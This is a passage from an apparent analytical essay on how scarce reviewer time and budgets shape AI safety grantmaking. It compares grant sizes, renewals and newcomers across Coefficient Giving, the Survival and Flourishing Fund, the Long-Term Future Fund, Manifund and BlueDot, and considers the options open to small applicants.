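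Coefficient has a sound reason to leave small proposals unread if active grantmaking works as well as Muehlhauser believes. But if it works as poorly as Scher fears, a reviewer hour is worth much less than the figures above imply, and Coefficient should probably be reading more small proposals.

### When money is the scarce thing

If the same ten grantmakers had only $5 million, large grants would lose their advantage. The team could still make 100 grants, now averaging $50,000. A $1 million grant would take a fifth of the budget and displace 20 average grants, so it would have to do as much good as all 20 together. Making 19 fewer grants would save 57 reviews, since the team reviews three applications for each grant, but it has time for those reviews anyway. In the model, w falls toward zero and so does the threshold, while m rises because a kept dollar can soon go to another good project.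 The funder should choose the projects that do the most good per dollar, and cheap projects compete well on that measure.

AI safety has been in both situations within a few years. While running a grants round in the winter of 2021–22, Alexander heard from the Long-Term Future Fund that it would pay for every good AI-related proposal the round attracted. By July 2023, according to the post that McAleese replied to, money had become the limit. A round called Lightspeed Grants had reportedly drawn far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but several commenters in the field agreed with it, and one blamed the shortage on the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had helped the field grow quickly. Grantmakers had previously said, consistently, that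 most people asked for too little, but the post suggested that applicants might now improve their chances by asking for less.

One funder can also be short of money while another is short of staff time. McAleese thought this was roughly the situation in 2023. Open Philanthropy spent about 14 times as much on AI safety as the Long-Term Future Fund, and its staff had reportedly said that they couldn't find enough qualified grantmakers to hand the money out quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was willing to make small grants, may have been short of money. A small applicant could therefore miss out at Open Philanthropy for lack of staff time and at the Long-Term Future Fund for lack of money.

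A funder might raise its bar because it is short of money or because it wants fewer proposals to review, so a high bar alone doesn't show which resource is scarce. Another commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar after FTX collapsed, as a funder short of money would. The objection is fair, especially as the commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy's stated reason was the smaller total amount of money. Time is more clearly the scarce resource when a funder has money it intends to spend but leaves plausible proposals in a queue. Muehlhauser describes Coefficient as being in this position in 2026. Some grantees were waiting for a decision on renewal or expansion, and staff wouldn't have time to look at them soon.

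### The other things a funder can do

A funder with more money than reviewer time has alternatives to making larger grants. Open Philanthropy faced this choice early on. In 2014, it recommended only about $8 million of grants, on top of $15 million that Good Ventures gave to charities recommended by Open Philanthropy's sister organization, GiveWell. It hoped to reach hundreds of millions a year. In *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, Karnofsky (2015) considered holding on to the money, asking others to regrant it, investigating less, and building up the staff first.

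Holding on to the money makes sense when m is high. Karnofsky suggested asking whether a borderline grant today would be worse than the last grant of some future year, when the organization would be giving away hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought it plausible that even that last grant would be better, because specialists would have chosen it and because GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, could always absorb any remaining money. Waiting a few years therefore seemed to lose little. This argument is harder to make for AI safety in 2026 if, as Coefficient's staff believe, critical gaps need filling before powerful AI arrives.

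Investigating less lowers h. Karnofsky worried that quick grants would take more time than they seemed to, since grantees want to know their odds of renewal and any grant can affect how outsiders see the funder. But AI safety funders seem to be investigating less anyway. Hazell wrote in June 2026 that they were requiring less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

Open Philanthropy chose to build up its staff. Karnofsky imagined around 20 program officers who would each recommend tens of millions of dollars a year, which is close to what Muehlhauser now expects of a new hire. But hiring has been slow. Muehlhauser says Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to, because too few applicants meet its standards and managers have little time to spare.

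Several commenters found this hard to reconcile with the supposed urgency, and in late June 2026 another posted a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Their objection is reasonable. If an hour of review is worth thousands of dollars, a somewhat weaker grantmaker would still be worth hiring, unless weak hires do real damage or take up a lot of a manager's time. Karnofsky feared a similar problem, that a funder could give a new hire trust and autonomy too quickly and then spend years recommending grants with someone ineffective.

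The funder can also delegate small grants to an organization whose reviewers' time is less valuable. A Coefficient grantmaker who spends 40 hours on a $50,000 proposal may be giving up work on a grant of several million dollars. A reviewer at a small fund would otherwise be working on another small proposal, so the 40 hours may be well worth spending there.

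## Why the large grants go to organizations funders already know

A shortage of reviewer time gives a funder a reason to make large grants, but it doesn't determine who should get them. A funder with $300 million and time to review a hundred grants could give $3 million each to a hundred groups it had never heard of. It is more likely to choose established organizations, partly because they can spend that much. These organizations have a legal entity, staff, a track record and earlier grants from major funders.

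### Who can use a large sum

To use a $2 million grant, an independent researcher would have to build an organization by hiring people, renting an office and setting up a payroll. A group that already has managers can grow much faster. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that started in 2022, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a governance division, support at least 20 fellows annually and add a third yearly workshop.

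Funders also encourage this kind of growth. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described how staff urge strong grantees to ask for more, including higher salaries and bigger computing budgets. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, got more than $70 million over two years.

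New organizations can also get large grants. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. Neither organization had a track record, but Irving was well known in the field and Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Having an unknown founder probably hurts an organization's chances of getting a large grant more than being new does.

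### What a funder already knows at renewal

When an organization seeks a renewal, the funder already knows its leaders and theory of change, and has usually watched it work. Open Philanthropy wrote in an older description of its methods that its regular check-ins with grantees were central to deciding whether to renew a grant and for how much, and that they also informed other grants in the same area.

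When Coefficient Giving investigates a renewal, it concentrates on what has happened since the last grant, and the work is sometimes faster and simpler. Funds that normally ask for an early write-up for senior staff often skip it for renewals, unless the new grant is significantly larger than the old one. A fund may therefore still ask for the write-up if a grantee wants to triple its budget.

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that grantmakers were so busy and suspected that many grants were renewals that needed little review. For MATS or Redwood, he expected the work to be mostly reading their plans and signing off. The Coefficient grantmaker cb replied in the comments on the lukeprog post that some renewals are very quick, but that grantmakers choose to spend longer on others, commenting on plans, encouraging expansion and helping with important hires. One of cb's colleagues was working closely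 with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing security problems and on new programs to address them.

Even when a renewal of this kind takes a long time, the grantmaker could responsibly have approved it sooner than a grant to an unfamiliar organization. The rest of the time goes to help that the grantmaker has decided is worth giving, although that time could have gone to a newcomer.

Renewals probably also have a higher acceptance rate, which can save as much time per grant as a shorter review. Each new grant took 120 hours in the earlier example, where a review took 40 hours and the funder accepted one application in three. Suppose, again for illustration, that a renewal takes 15 hours to review and the funder accepts nine in ten, so that each renewal granted takes about 17 hours. If every grant is worth $1 million, an hour of reviewing leads to about $60,000 in renewals or $8,300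 in new grants. To justify the reviewer's time equally well, a newcomer asking for the same amount would need to offer about seven times as much gain per dollar as a renewal, with both gains measured against the funder keeping the money.

A funder may not save much money at first by refusing a renewal. When Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team decides not to renew a grant, it often gives the grantee one more year of funding at the same annual level. This policy is humane, but it makes replacing an old grantee with a new one more expensive. Coefficient's AI teams may handle this differently.

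### Relying on other funders

A track record can replace some investigation even when the funder has never supported the organization. A reviewer can read its published work, see who has joined it and find out who else has funded it. FAR.AI presented its support from several funders as a "strong vote of confidence" in its research, and a busy reviewer might reasonably agree. Hazell also lists talking with people at other funders as a normal part of a grantmaker's job, partly so that they can advise each other on grants.

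Funders' decisions to support the same organization may not be independent. If four funders support it mainly because a fifth has investigated it, all five grants depend on one investigation. A good record can also mislead funders. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, the commenter Ebenezer Dukakis cited Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight.

The absence of a grant is even harder to interpret. Muehlhauser explained that an organization Coefficient likes may still lack money because it wants other funders, because Coefficient funded it recently, or because its renewal is waiting in the queue. In other cases, Coefficient may know something unfavorable. Another commenter, Larks, suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant. Without that information, other funders could mistake an organization in the queue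 for one that Coefficient had turned down.

Reviewers rely most on what they already know when they are short of time. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, each reviewer was supposed to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or at most nine minutes per application. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), had already evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds and spent more than the expected time, but still felt he had far too little. So knowing the applicants helps, but it doesn't make a round of that size manageable.

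Zvi expects the new donors from AI companies to have more trouble, since most will be busy and experts in something else. He thinks that by default they will put a lot of money into "legible, safe choices" (ones an outsider can easily assess) and cautious regranting organizations, and miss small or weird opportunities. The prediction seems plausible, but Zvi made it while promoting a platform that is meant to prevent this outcome and pays its evaluators, including him, a share of the money they direct. It is also largely untested, because many of these donors can't sell most of their shares yet.

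### Getting a grant approved

Hazell points out that senior staff may not see why a specialist is so excited about a project. This problem is worse when they don't know the applicant. With a renewal, the people approving the grant have usually heard the case before and can see what the last grant paid for. The grantmaker has to explain everything when an unknown applicant proposes an unusual idea. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar get rejected or sit in the queue, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. A grantmaker who has time to argue for only one of two promising projects will be tempted to pick the one that is easier to explain.

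This pressure is probably weaker at Coefficient Giving now than when Hazell worked there. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It has also moved more decisions closer to the people who know the subject. The pressure remains at any funder where several generalists must approve a proposal.

### How one grant leads to the next

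Each grant makes the next one easier to review. It pays for work that the funder can judge, and regular conversations during the grant help the grantmaker get to know the people running the organization. Other funders notice the grant and may add their own, which makes the organization look safer. The organization also hires staff, so it can use a larger sum next time. A newcomer that narrowly misses a first grant gets none of these advantages, even if it was just as good as the organization that was funded.

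MATS is the best-known example of a small grant that grew into something large, but even its first grant seems to have gone to a familiar institution. The students' first $250,000, which Alexander Berger describes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), seems to match a public grant of the same year and amount in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. That grant went to Stanford University to help two faculty members who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" expand their work with students. Both were fellows at a Stanford center that Open Philanthropy had already supported. If this is the grant Berger meant, the students' program was new, but the money went to a famous university and to academics with a link to an earlier grantee.

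In January 2021, the two academics' Stanford Existential Risks Initiative got a follow-up grant of $1.5 million over two years, as Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records. The first grants for MATS under its own name totaled only $195,000 and seem to date from late 2021. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program*, they went to an existing charity that was collaborating with the Stanford group, so MATS could start without being a charity itself.

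After that, the grants grew quickly. Open Philanthropy recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort. The third received about $2 million in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*. By June 2024, MATS had its own organization and received nearly $3.4 million for its sixth and seventh programs, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. That is about $1.7 million per program, less than the third cohort received, so the total rose because the grant covered two programs.

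These records don't include the hours staff spent, so they can't show that the later grants took less time to review. The grants may have grown because the program worked. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

The example above suggests that some of the work in a first review saves time on later renewals. A new grant took 120 hours to review and a renewal took 17, so a grantee that wins four renewals takes about 187 hours in all, or 37 per grant. A funder that looks ahead should therefore be more willing to review newcomers than one that counts only this year's hours. The argument is weaker for a funder that expects powerful AI within two years, because four annual renewals would come too late.

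### Coefficient's turn toward new grantees

Coefficient has decided to make that investment, although mostly by looking for founders itself. In December 2025, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, announced in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient wanted to scale up active grantmaking dramatically and was hiring recruiters to search for founders. The founders were meant to fill gaps such as the need for better systems for reporting AI incidents and for technology to verify international AI treaties.

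In the March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that giving more to existing grantees competes with creating new ones for scarce grantmaker time, though new grantees can bring greater benefits later. Berger expected some teams to focus on existing grantees and others on new ones, and warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 as a result. By September, however, Coefficient's giving for technical AI safety, security and field-building was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, with very large grants to both old and new organizations.

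This is a problem for the simplest version of the review-cost argument. If Coefficient only wanted to move as much money as possible per hour of work, it would clear its queue of good grantees waiting for renewal or expansion before spending months looking for founders. Instead, it is giving much of its new hires' time to the search.

Looking for new grantees is different from being open to strangers, though. When Coefficient Giving closed its request for proposals in AI governance, people with ideas its staff hadn't thought of lost one way to reach it. It has since opened another, *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. Scouts and referrals may favor people who already have connections, and Coefficient is especially interested in staff at leading AI companies. But Muehlhauser reports that much of the success so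 far has come from finding people outside the team's immediate networks.

### Other reasons to prefer familiar grantees

A funder with unlimited reviewers would still renew many grants, because an organization that has done good work will probably do more of it. But past success is better evidence about the work an organization already does than about its next expansion. In a fair comparison, judges would evaluate a funder's weakest renewals and the best newcomers it turned away, without knowing which were which. If the renewals did more good per dollar, merit would explain much of the preference for established organizations.

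Hiring more staff would also not remove funders' concern for reputation. The commenter Jay K notes that grantmakers often have to avoid risks to their donors' reputations. A funder worried about its reputation will refuse some projects after a full review, and may drop a familiar grantee that becomes controversial. Lack of time instead leads funders to leave proposals unread or half-read, which is closer to what Hazell describes. Funders could distinguish the two causes by recording why they turned each proposal down.

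The effect of social networks is harder to separate from that of review cost, because reviewers need less time to learn about an applicant they already know. The field is small enough for such ties to be common. Berger mentions in the letter that his wife joined the staff of MATS in December, long after Coefficient began funding it. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, Jenna Parr, claimed that the recent graduates Muehlhauser had named as successful hires all went to Harvard or Oxford. This is weak evidence about who gets grants, but reviewers from similar backgrounds may well know similar people. Funders could test how much personal acquaintance matters in the first reading by hiding applicants' names.

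The most direct way to test the effect of review cost is to change it, as Coefficient did in the spring of 2026 with a project to speed up its grantmaking. If review cost had been keeping newcomers out, their share of grants should rise afterwards. But Coefficient was also spending far more and looking for founders in the same months, so a rise could have several causes.

A funder could run a cleaner test by fully reviewing a random sample of the unfamiliar proposals it would normally set aside for lack of time. If hardly any cleared the funding bar, the grantmakers' quick judgments would be sound, and more reviewer time would do little for newcomers. If a third did, lack of time would be keeping out many good projects.

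## What the figures on grant size show

If reviewer time shapes grants as it does in the model, public records should show some of the effects. Funders with a lot of money per reviewer should make larger grants than funders with little. Grants should grow when a funder's budget grows faster than its review team, and organizations it has funded before should get more than newcomers. The records mostly fit these predictions, but they are patchy, and some fit other explanations just as well.

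### Average grants

The first table combines figures from the summer 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, EA Funds' lifetime figures for the Long-Term Future Fund, and the running totals on BlueDot's *Grants* page as of November 23, 2026. "Staff" means full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

| Funder | Period | Money | Grants | Average grant | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $400 million | 226 | about $1.8 million | 70 |
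| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | 89 | about $390,000 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | 27 | about $370,000 | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | just under $35 million | over 820 | about $42,000 | 1 |
| Manifund | 2025 | $6 million | 234 | about $26,000 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | to November 2026 | $11.9 million | 1,473 | about $8,100 | 1 |

Coefficient and Manifund made almost the same number of grants in 2025, but Coefficient gave away about 67 times as much money. So the largest funder in the field puts its extra money into larger grants rather than more grants, as the mechanism predicts. The exact ratio is less certain, because a later edition of the bulletin lists Manifund's average grant as $42,000.

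A few very large grants pull these averages up. In 2025, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its page of recent AI grants listed amounts for 24 of them. The mean was $1.16 million, but the median was only about $600,000, and the five largest grants made up two-thirds of the money. Six of the 24 were for $100,000 or less and together made up about 1% of the total.

Those six show that a small grant need not go to a small or new applicant. One paid for prizes at a hackathon. The other five went to SecureBio (twice), Epoch AI, UC Berkeley and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Epoch received $70,000 to improve a mathematics benchmark, and the same page lists $4.1 million in general support for Epoch. A funder that already knows an organization can presumably add a small grant without much extra review, so Coefficient's small grants are poor evidence that it is open to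 unknown applicants.

BlueDot's average is also misleading. Its Rapid Grants average about $3,200, while the 114 grants in its other three programs average about $67,000 and account for 64% of the money. Some of that money funds work on biological threats, not AI.

Grant size also depends on how a funder divides up its commitments. Coefficient's $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI, which Longterm Wiki lists in a copy of Coefficient's data, covers three years but counts as one grant. It makes up about 7% of the $400 million. By contrast, Open Philanthropy made four grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in November 2024 and February 2025, worth $4.4 million in total. Their average of $1.1 million understates how much Open Philanthropy was committing to one organization.

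The $400 million also leaves out grants that Coefficient doesn't publish, and outsiders can't tell whether those are larger or smaller than the published ones. Some money appears in the table twice, because large funders give to smaller ones. In late 2021, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1,417,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, enough for about 33 grants of the latter's average size. Not all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post that sorted the fund's 2025 grantees by subject, put the AI share at 86%.

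### Dollars per staff hour

A calculation using figures from around 2016 divided three foundations' annual grants by their total staff time, assuming 2,000 hours per employee. The Gates Foundation, with about $4.2 billion in grants and 1,500 staff, came to $1,400 in grants per staff hour. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation came to $1,850, and Open Philanthropy to somewhere between $1,250 and $2,500. The calculation's summary range was roughly $1,000 to $3,000.

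By the same method, Coefficient's AI work came to about $2,900 per staff hour in 2025. The other funders are surprisingly close, with about $3,000 for Manifund, $2,500 for Schmidt Sciences and $2,200 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview, with $60 million and 13 staff, comes to about $2,300, and Macroscopic Ventures, with $30 million and eight staff, comes to about $1,900.

Like the earlier figures for staff hours per grant, these don't look like the result of a fixed cost. Coefficient's average grant is about 70 times as large as Manifund's, but Coefficient seems to give out no more money per staff hour.

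Staff counts are a poor measure of review time. Manifund's figure counts only one employee, so adding a second would halve it, and it leaves out the regrantors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's eight staff include people who build software and run the process, while outside reviewers judge the applications. The fund had twelve of these reviewers in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. If each spent 100 hours, which is only a guess, they moved about $29,000 per hour of review.

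Coefficient's figure is also much higher if it counts only the people who investigate grants. Jake Mendel's post *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) reports that the technical AI safety team had three grant investigators and would make more than $140 million in grants that year. That is over $23,000 per investigator hour, about eight times the figure for the whole AI staff. The true figure could be higher, because the team had fewer investigators earlier in the year, or lower, because managers also work on grants. The similar totals per staff hour are therefore weak evidence of how much review time a dollar of small grants takes compared with a dollar of large ones.

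The change from 2025 to 2026 is easier to interpret because it compares each funder with itself. If Coefficient makes $1 billion in AI grants with the same 70 people, it will move about $7,100 per staff hour, or about $6,700 with the 75 staff in the later edition of the bulletin. Longview would move about $13,500 per staff hour with its expected $350 million, and Macroscopic about $6,300 with its planned $100 million. These estimates assume little or no hiring, and the 2025 figures are probably too low because they use staff counts from 2026. Even so, money per staff hour seems to be rising severalfold in a year.

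Larger grants are one way to absorb the increase, and Coefficient has made some. The awards to Resolution, Epoch AI and Redwood Research total nearly $300 million, about three-quarters as much as all of its public AI grants in 2025, though two of the three cover more than one year.

### Changes over time

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every grant it has recommended since 2019, which makes it the best source on trends. The table below covers its main rounds since 2023. The last column excludes matching pledges, which began in 2025, because the fund pays them only if the organization raises money elsewhere. The late 2023 row excludes $9.6 million in grants that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, organized.

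| Round | Money | Grants | Median grant | Median without pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $21 million | 29 | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| Late 2023 | $11.7 million | 47 | $126,000 | $126,000 |
| 2024 | $19.9 million | 80 | $165,000 | $165,000 |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | 88 | $240,000 | about $170,000 |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | 115 | $329,000 | $297,000 |

The median grant doubled between 2024 and 2026, but it was slightly lower in 2026 than in early 2023. The fund had about as much money in the early 2023 round as in 2024 but made fewer than half as many grants, so the size of its budget doesn't determine how many grants it makes. The median has risen a lot since the last round of 2019, when it was $50,000.

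The change from 2024 to 2025 comes closest to a test of the mechanism, because twelve people reviewed applications in both years. Total funding grew by 73% and the number of grants by only 10%, so the average grant rose from about $250,000 to about $390,000, as should happen when a budget grows without additional reviewers.

But the median grant hardly changed in 2025 if pledges are left out. Leaving them out may go too far, since many applicants chose a pledge in place of some or all of an ordinary grant, which improved their evaluations. A fair comparison with 2024 probably lies between the medians with and without pledges. Much of the growth was among the largest awards. With pledges included, three awards were at least $1 million in 2024, eight in 2025 and 18 in 2026.

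Nearly all the additional money in 2026 came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder and gave about $29 million, while Tallinn's own total stayed near $34 million. Moskovitz's money went into 70 grants, and Tallinn paid part of every one. Adding a second rich donor therefore seems to have enlarged grants more than it widened the list of grantees. It may have widened the list a little, because Tallinn's share was sometimes tiny. Less Death, a longevity group, got $13,000 from Tallinn and $740,000 from Moskovitz, and might have received almost nothing without Moskovitz.

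The reviews also partly determined the budget. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million in 2024 and distributed $19.9 million. For its main round in 2026, the fund estimated $14 million to $28 million and recommended more than twice as much. In the model, a funder starts with a budget and looks for ways to spend it. These donors seem to have decided to spend more after seeing the applications, which would produce larger grants even with plenty of reviewers.

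The Long-Term Future Fund's grants show no such growth. *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on one batch of the fund's grants, lists 18 grantees who received $982,469 in total, or about $55,000 each. That is a little above the fund's lifetime average of $42,000. This fits the mechanism, because the fund was often short of money and had no reason to make its grants larger. But the fund was set up to make small grants, so it would have made them anyway.

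### The share going to earlier grantees

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 69% of its grant money in 2025 and 64% in 2026 to organizations and projects it had funded before. These shares are approximate because some grantees have changed their names or moved to a new host organization. In 2026 the median grant was about $496,000 for earlier grantees and $238,000 for newcomers.

Newcomers did better than one might expect from those figures. They received about two in five of the grants in 2026, including two of the three largest, which went to Oath Technologies (almost $3 million) and Atlas Computing ($2.8 million). But both receive their money through Convergent Research, which had its own grant from the fund in 2022. The first grants for MATS also supported a project that was new to its funder through a charity the funder already knew.

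Earlier grantees' share may also be high partly because the list of past grantees gets longer every year. Even a funder that paid no attention to past grants would give more and more of its money to organizations on that list. Separating this effect from a preference for earlier grantees would require comparing their success rates with those of newcomers who asked for similar amounts, but the grant lists leave out rejected applicants.

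At least two-fifths of the $27.9 million on Coefficient's 2025 page went to organizations that had received earlier grants, counting only GovAI, Epoch, MIT, MATS and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The true share is probably well above that, since several of the other recipients are also long-standing organizations. But a repeat grant doesn't always mean the funder favors an organization. Open Philanthropy once gave the Center for AI Safety almost $1.9 million as an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations as the funder withdrew.

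### Mandates and growing organizations

Funders have different purposes, and this alone could explain much of the variation in the first table. The new Transformative AI Fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and plans none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future, so its average grant will be small no matter how long its reviews take. Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic research, and a professor's project tends to cost more than an individual's pilot and less than a think tank.

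But mandates can partly depend on review costs. EA Funds explains its choice partly by arguing that established organizations already have institutional funders, which work at a scale where evaluating smaller grants is rarely practical. If that is right, the new fund's mandate is to make small grants because review costs keep large funders away from them. The mandate would then be an indirect way that review costs affect grant size, rather than a competing explanation.

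Organizations have also grown, and an organization with more staff needs more money. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, received $370,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023, then $586,000, $1.1 million and $1.8 million in the next three years, counting pledges. But grants to the research group Timaeus fell from $455,000 to $276,000 over the first three of those rounds before rising to $829,000. It isn't clear from these amounts whether the fund was responding to good work or avoiding the effort of finding new grantees. Coefficient's preference is at least partly deliberate, since lukeprog says its renewals focus especially on scaling up the best performers.

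Some grants become large because a grantmaker spends more time on them. Mendel recounts that Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations in which Mendel encouraged bigger plans, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They later started Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. A funder trying only to save time would have approved or refused the original $10,000 request. In the records, however, the grant appears only as a large grant to a new project.

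If the review-cost argument is right, hiring reviewers should increase the number of grants. Mandates and growing grantees give no reason to expect this. Mendel provides some evidence for it. Coefficient's technical team tripled its headcount in about a year and roughly tripled its grantmaking, with about the same spread of impact per dollar, in Mendel's judgment. Its spending rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. If the number of grants also tripled, the average grant grew by less than a fifth, while at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where the number of reviewers stayed at twelve, it grew by more than half.

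That contrast is the best support the public figures offer for the mechanism, but it rests on two funders and on a post written to recruit grantmakers. The technical team's money and staff also grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the additional grants. A team that hired more reviewers on an unchanged budget would be a better test.

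## What happens to independent researchers, new groups and small projects

Three invented applicants can show what it is like to apply for a small grant. Their requests are based on fictionalized applications that the Long-Term Future Fund published in about 2024. The fund had narrowly accepted or rejected the real versions in the previous six months.

- A researcher wants $60,000 to spend six months studying how language models understand their own situation and how to detect deception.
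- Two founders want about $87,000 to spend six months building a benchmark (a standard test) for goal-directed behavior in language models. The fund's version cost $65,000 for three people for three months each, and $87,000 is the same rate for two people for six months.
- Someone with a full-time job in industry wants $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with short programs that people can read.

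Real requests can be much smaller. In Manifund's *Career transition into AI control after postdoc*, a researcher asks for $15,520 to cover six months.

The table shows the main programs that accept applications from strangers and could cover these requests. The sizes and times come from Manifund's bulletin of November 1, 2026. Marcus Abramovitch runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund on Manifund's site. The GTR AI Safety Fund started in September, when the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

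| Program | Usual grant | Time to an answer | Requests it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | weekend project |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days on average | stipend |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | about 4 weeks | two founders |
| Falcon Fund | mainly $25,000–$150,000 | about a week | two founders, perhaps the stipend |
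| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | stipend, two founders |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first reply within 21 days | stipend, two founders |

### The researcher who needs six months' pay

Coefficient Giving used to take $60,000 requests like this one through a career development program, which aimed to answer within six weeks. In September 2026 it handed the program to BlueDot, which tends to be faster. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* gives a total of $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, so a $60,000 request is ordinary there.

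BlueDot wants evidence of recent work and may check a reference or interview the applicant. Grantees must work on the transition full-time, send weekly updates, and return any remaining money if they take a full-time job. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including China and India.

The Transformative AI Fund also accepts individuals, but its application form warns of longer waits than usual. By November 1, nearly three months after the fund launched, none of its grants had been made public. That may just be slow record-keeping, since EA Funds hadn't yet listed grants from any of its funds for that quarter.

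Applicants can also post a public proposal on Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* points out that there is no guarantee anyone with money will evaluate it, and that applicants can't share sensitive information privately.

Researchers need income while they wait for funding, and EA Funds warns that those who can't get it in time may choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Others keep the job they have. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) invited requests for $5,000 to $50,000, and a commenter called enterthewoods replied that $5,000 wouldn't do much. The commenter volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job and would leave that job only for enough money to live on. Brooks advised asking for the minimum that would let them leave, such as $30,000 for six months.

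A grant too small to replace a salary may therefore change almost nothing. But enterthewoods also liked working without pressure to produce results, and wanted more experience before switching. Some people who seem to be waiting for a grant may be fairly content to volunteer for now.

### The two founders

The founders could apply for the $87,000 through the programs in the table or the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for Speculation Grants, which they can approve outside the fund's main rounds. The main rounds are much slower. Applications for the 2026 round closed on April 22 and the results came out on September 30, more than five months later.

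Coefficient's programs are a poor fit for a small benchmark project. Project Tailwind, its call for new founders, starts at $200,000. Coefficient promises a decision within three months for its capacity-building program, but that program covers training, events and similar work, so a benchmark probably wouldn't qualify. It would suit a project like the $50,000 plan to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, which is also on the Long-Term Future Fund's list.

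Coefficient's AI governance call, which closed in January 2026, had a similar lower limit. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* put a typical first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient preferred that other funders support smaller projects, but would still consider one that those funders had rejected. A small project could therefore reach Coefficient only after other funders had spent time reviewing it. The document doesn't explain the preference, but a funder whose reviewers are short of time would be likely to adopt such a rule.

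Even a strong applicant to that call faced several stages. Applicants first filled out a one-hour form, which Coefficient aimed to answer within three weeks, and usually within one. Those who passed this stage spent two to six hours on a full proposal, then waited up to three more weeks to learn whether Coefficient would begin an investigation. An investigation typically takes another one to three months.

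*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grantees answering the same questions on slightly different forms for five funders. But most of these forms are short, so the founders probably lose more by waiting than by writing. If they have already quit their jobs, an eight-week wait uses up about $27,000 worth of their time at the rate in their budget, nearly a third of the grant. If they haven't quit, they lose less, but the benchmark may not get built.

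### The weekend project

The person who wants $6,000 is in the best position, because BlueDot's Rapid Grants answers faster than any other program in the table. Manifund also describes a program that the AI researcher Leo Gao launched the day he asked for help with the logistics. By the summer of 2026 it had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety. Gao sought unusual ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

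This applicant already has a salary, so a slow answer does little harm. The work may start later or use less computing power, but nobody has to leave the field.

People seeking small grants had much worse options in 2025. BlueDot made only 17 rapid grants that year, worth $9,516 in total. Astral Codex Ten funded some tiny projects, including $5,000 for software to write thousands of AI-generated novels about AI going well, but it didn't expect to run another round until late 2026 or early 2027.

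### Proposals that nobody had time to judge

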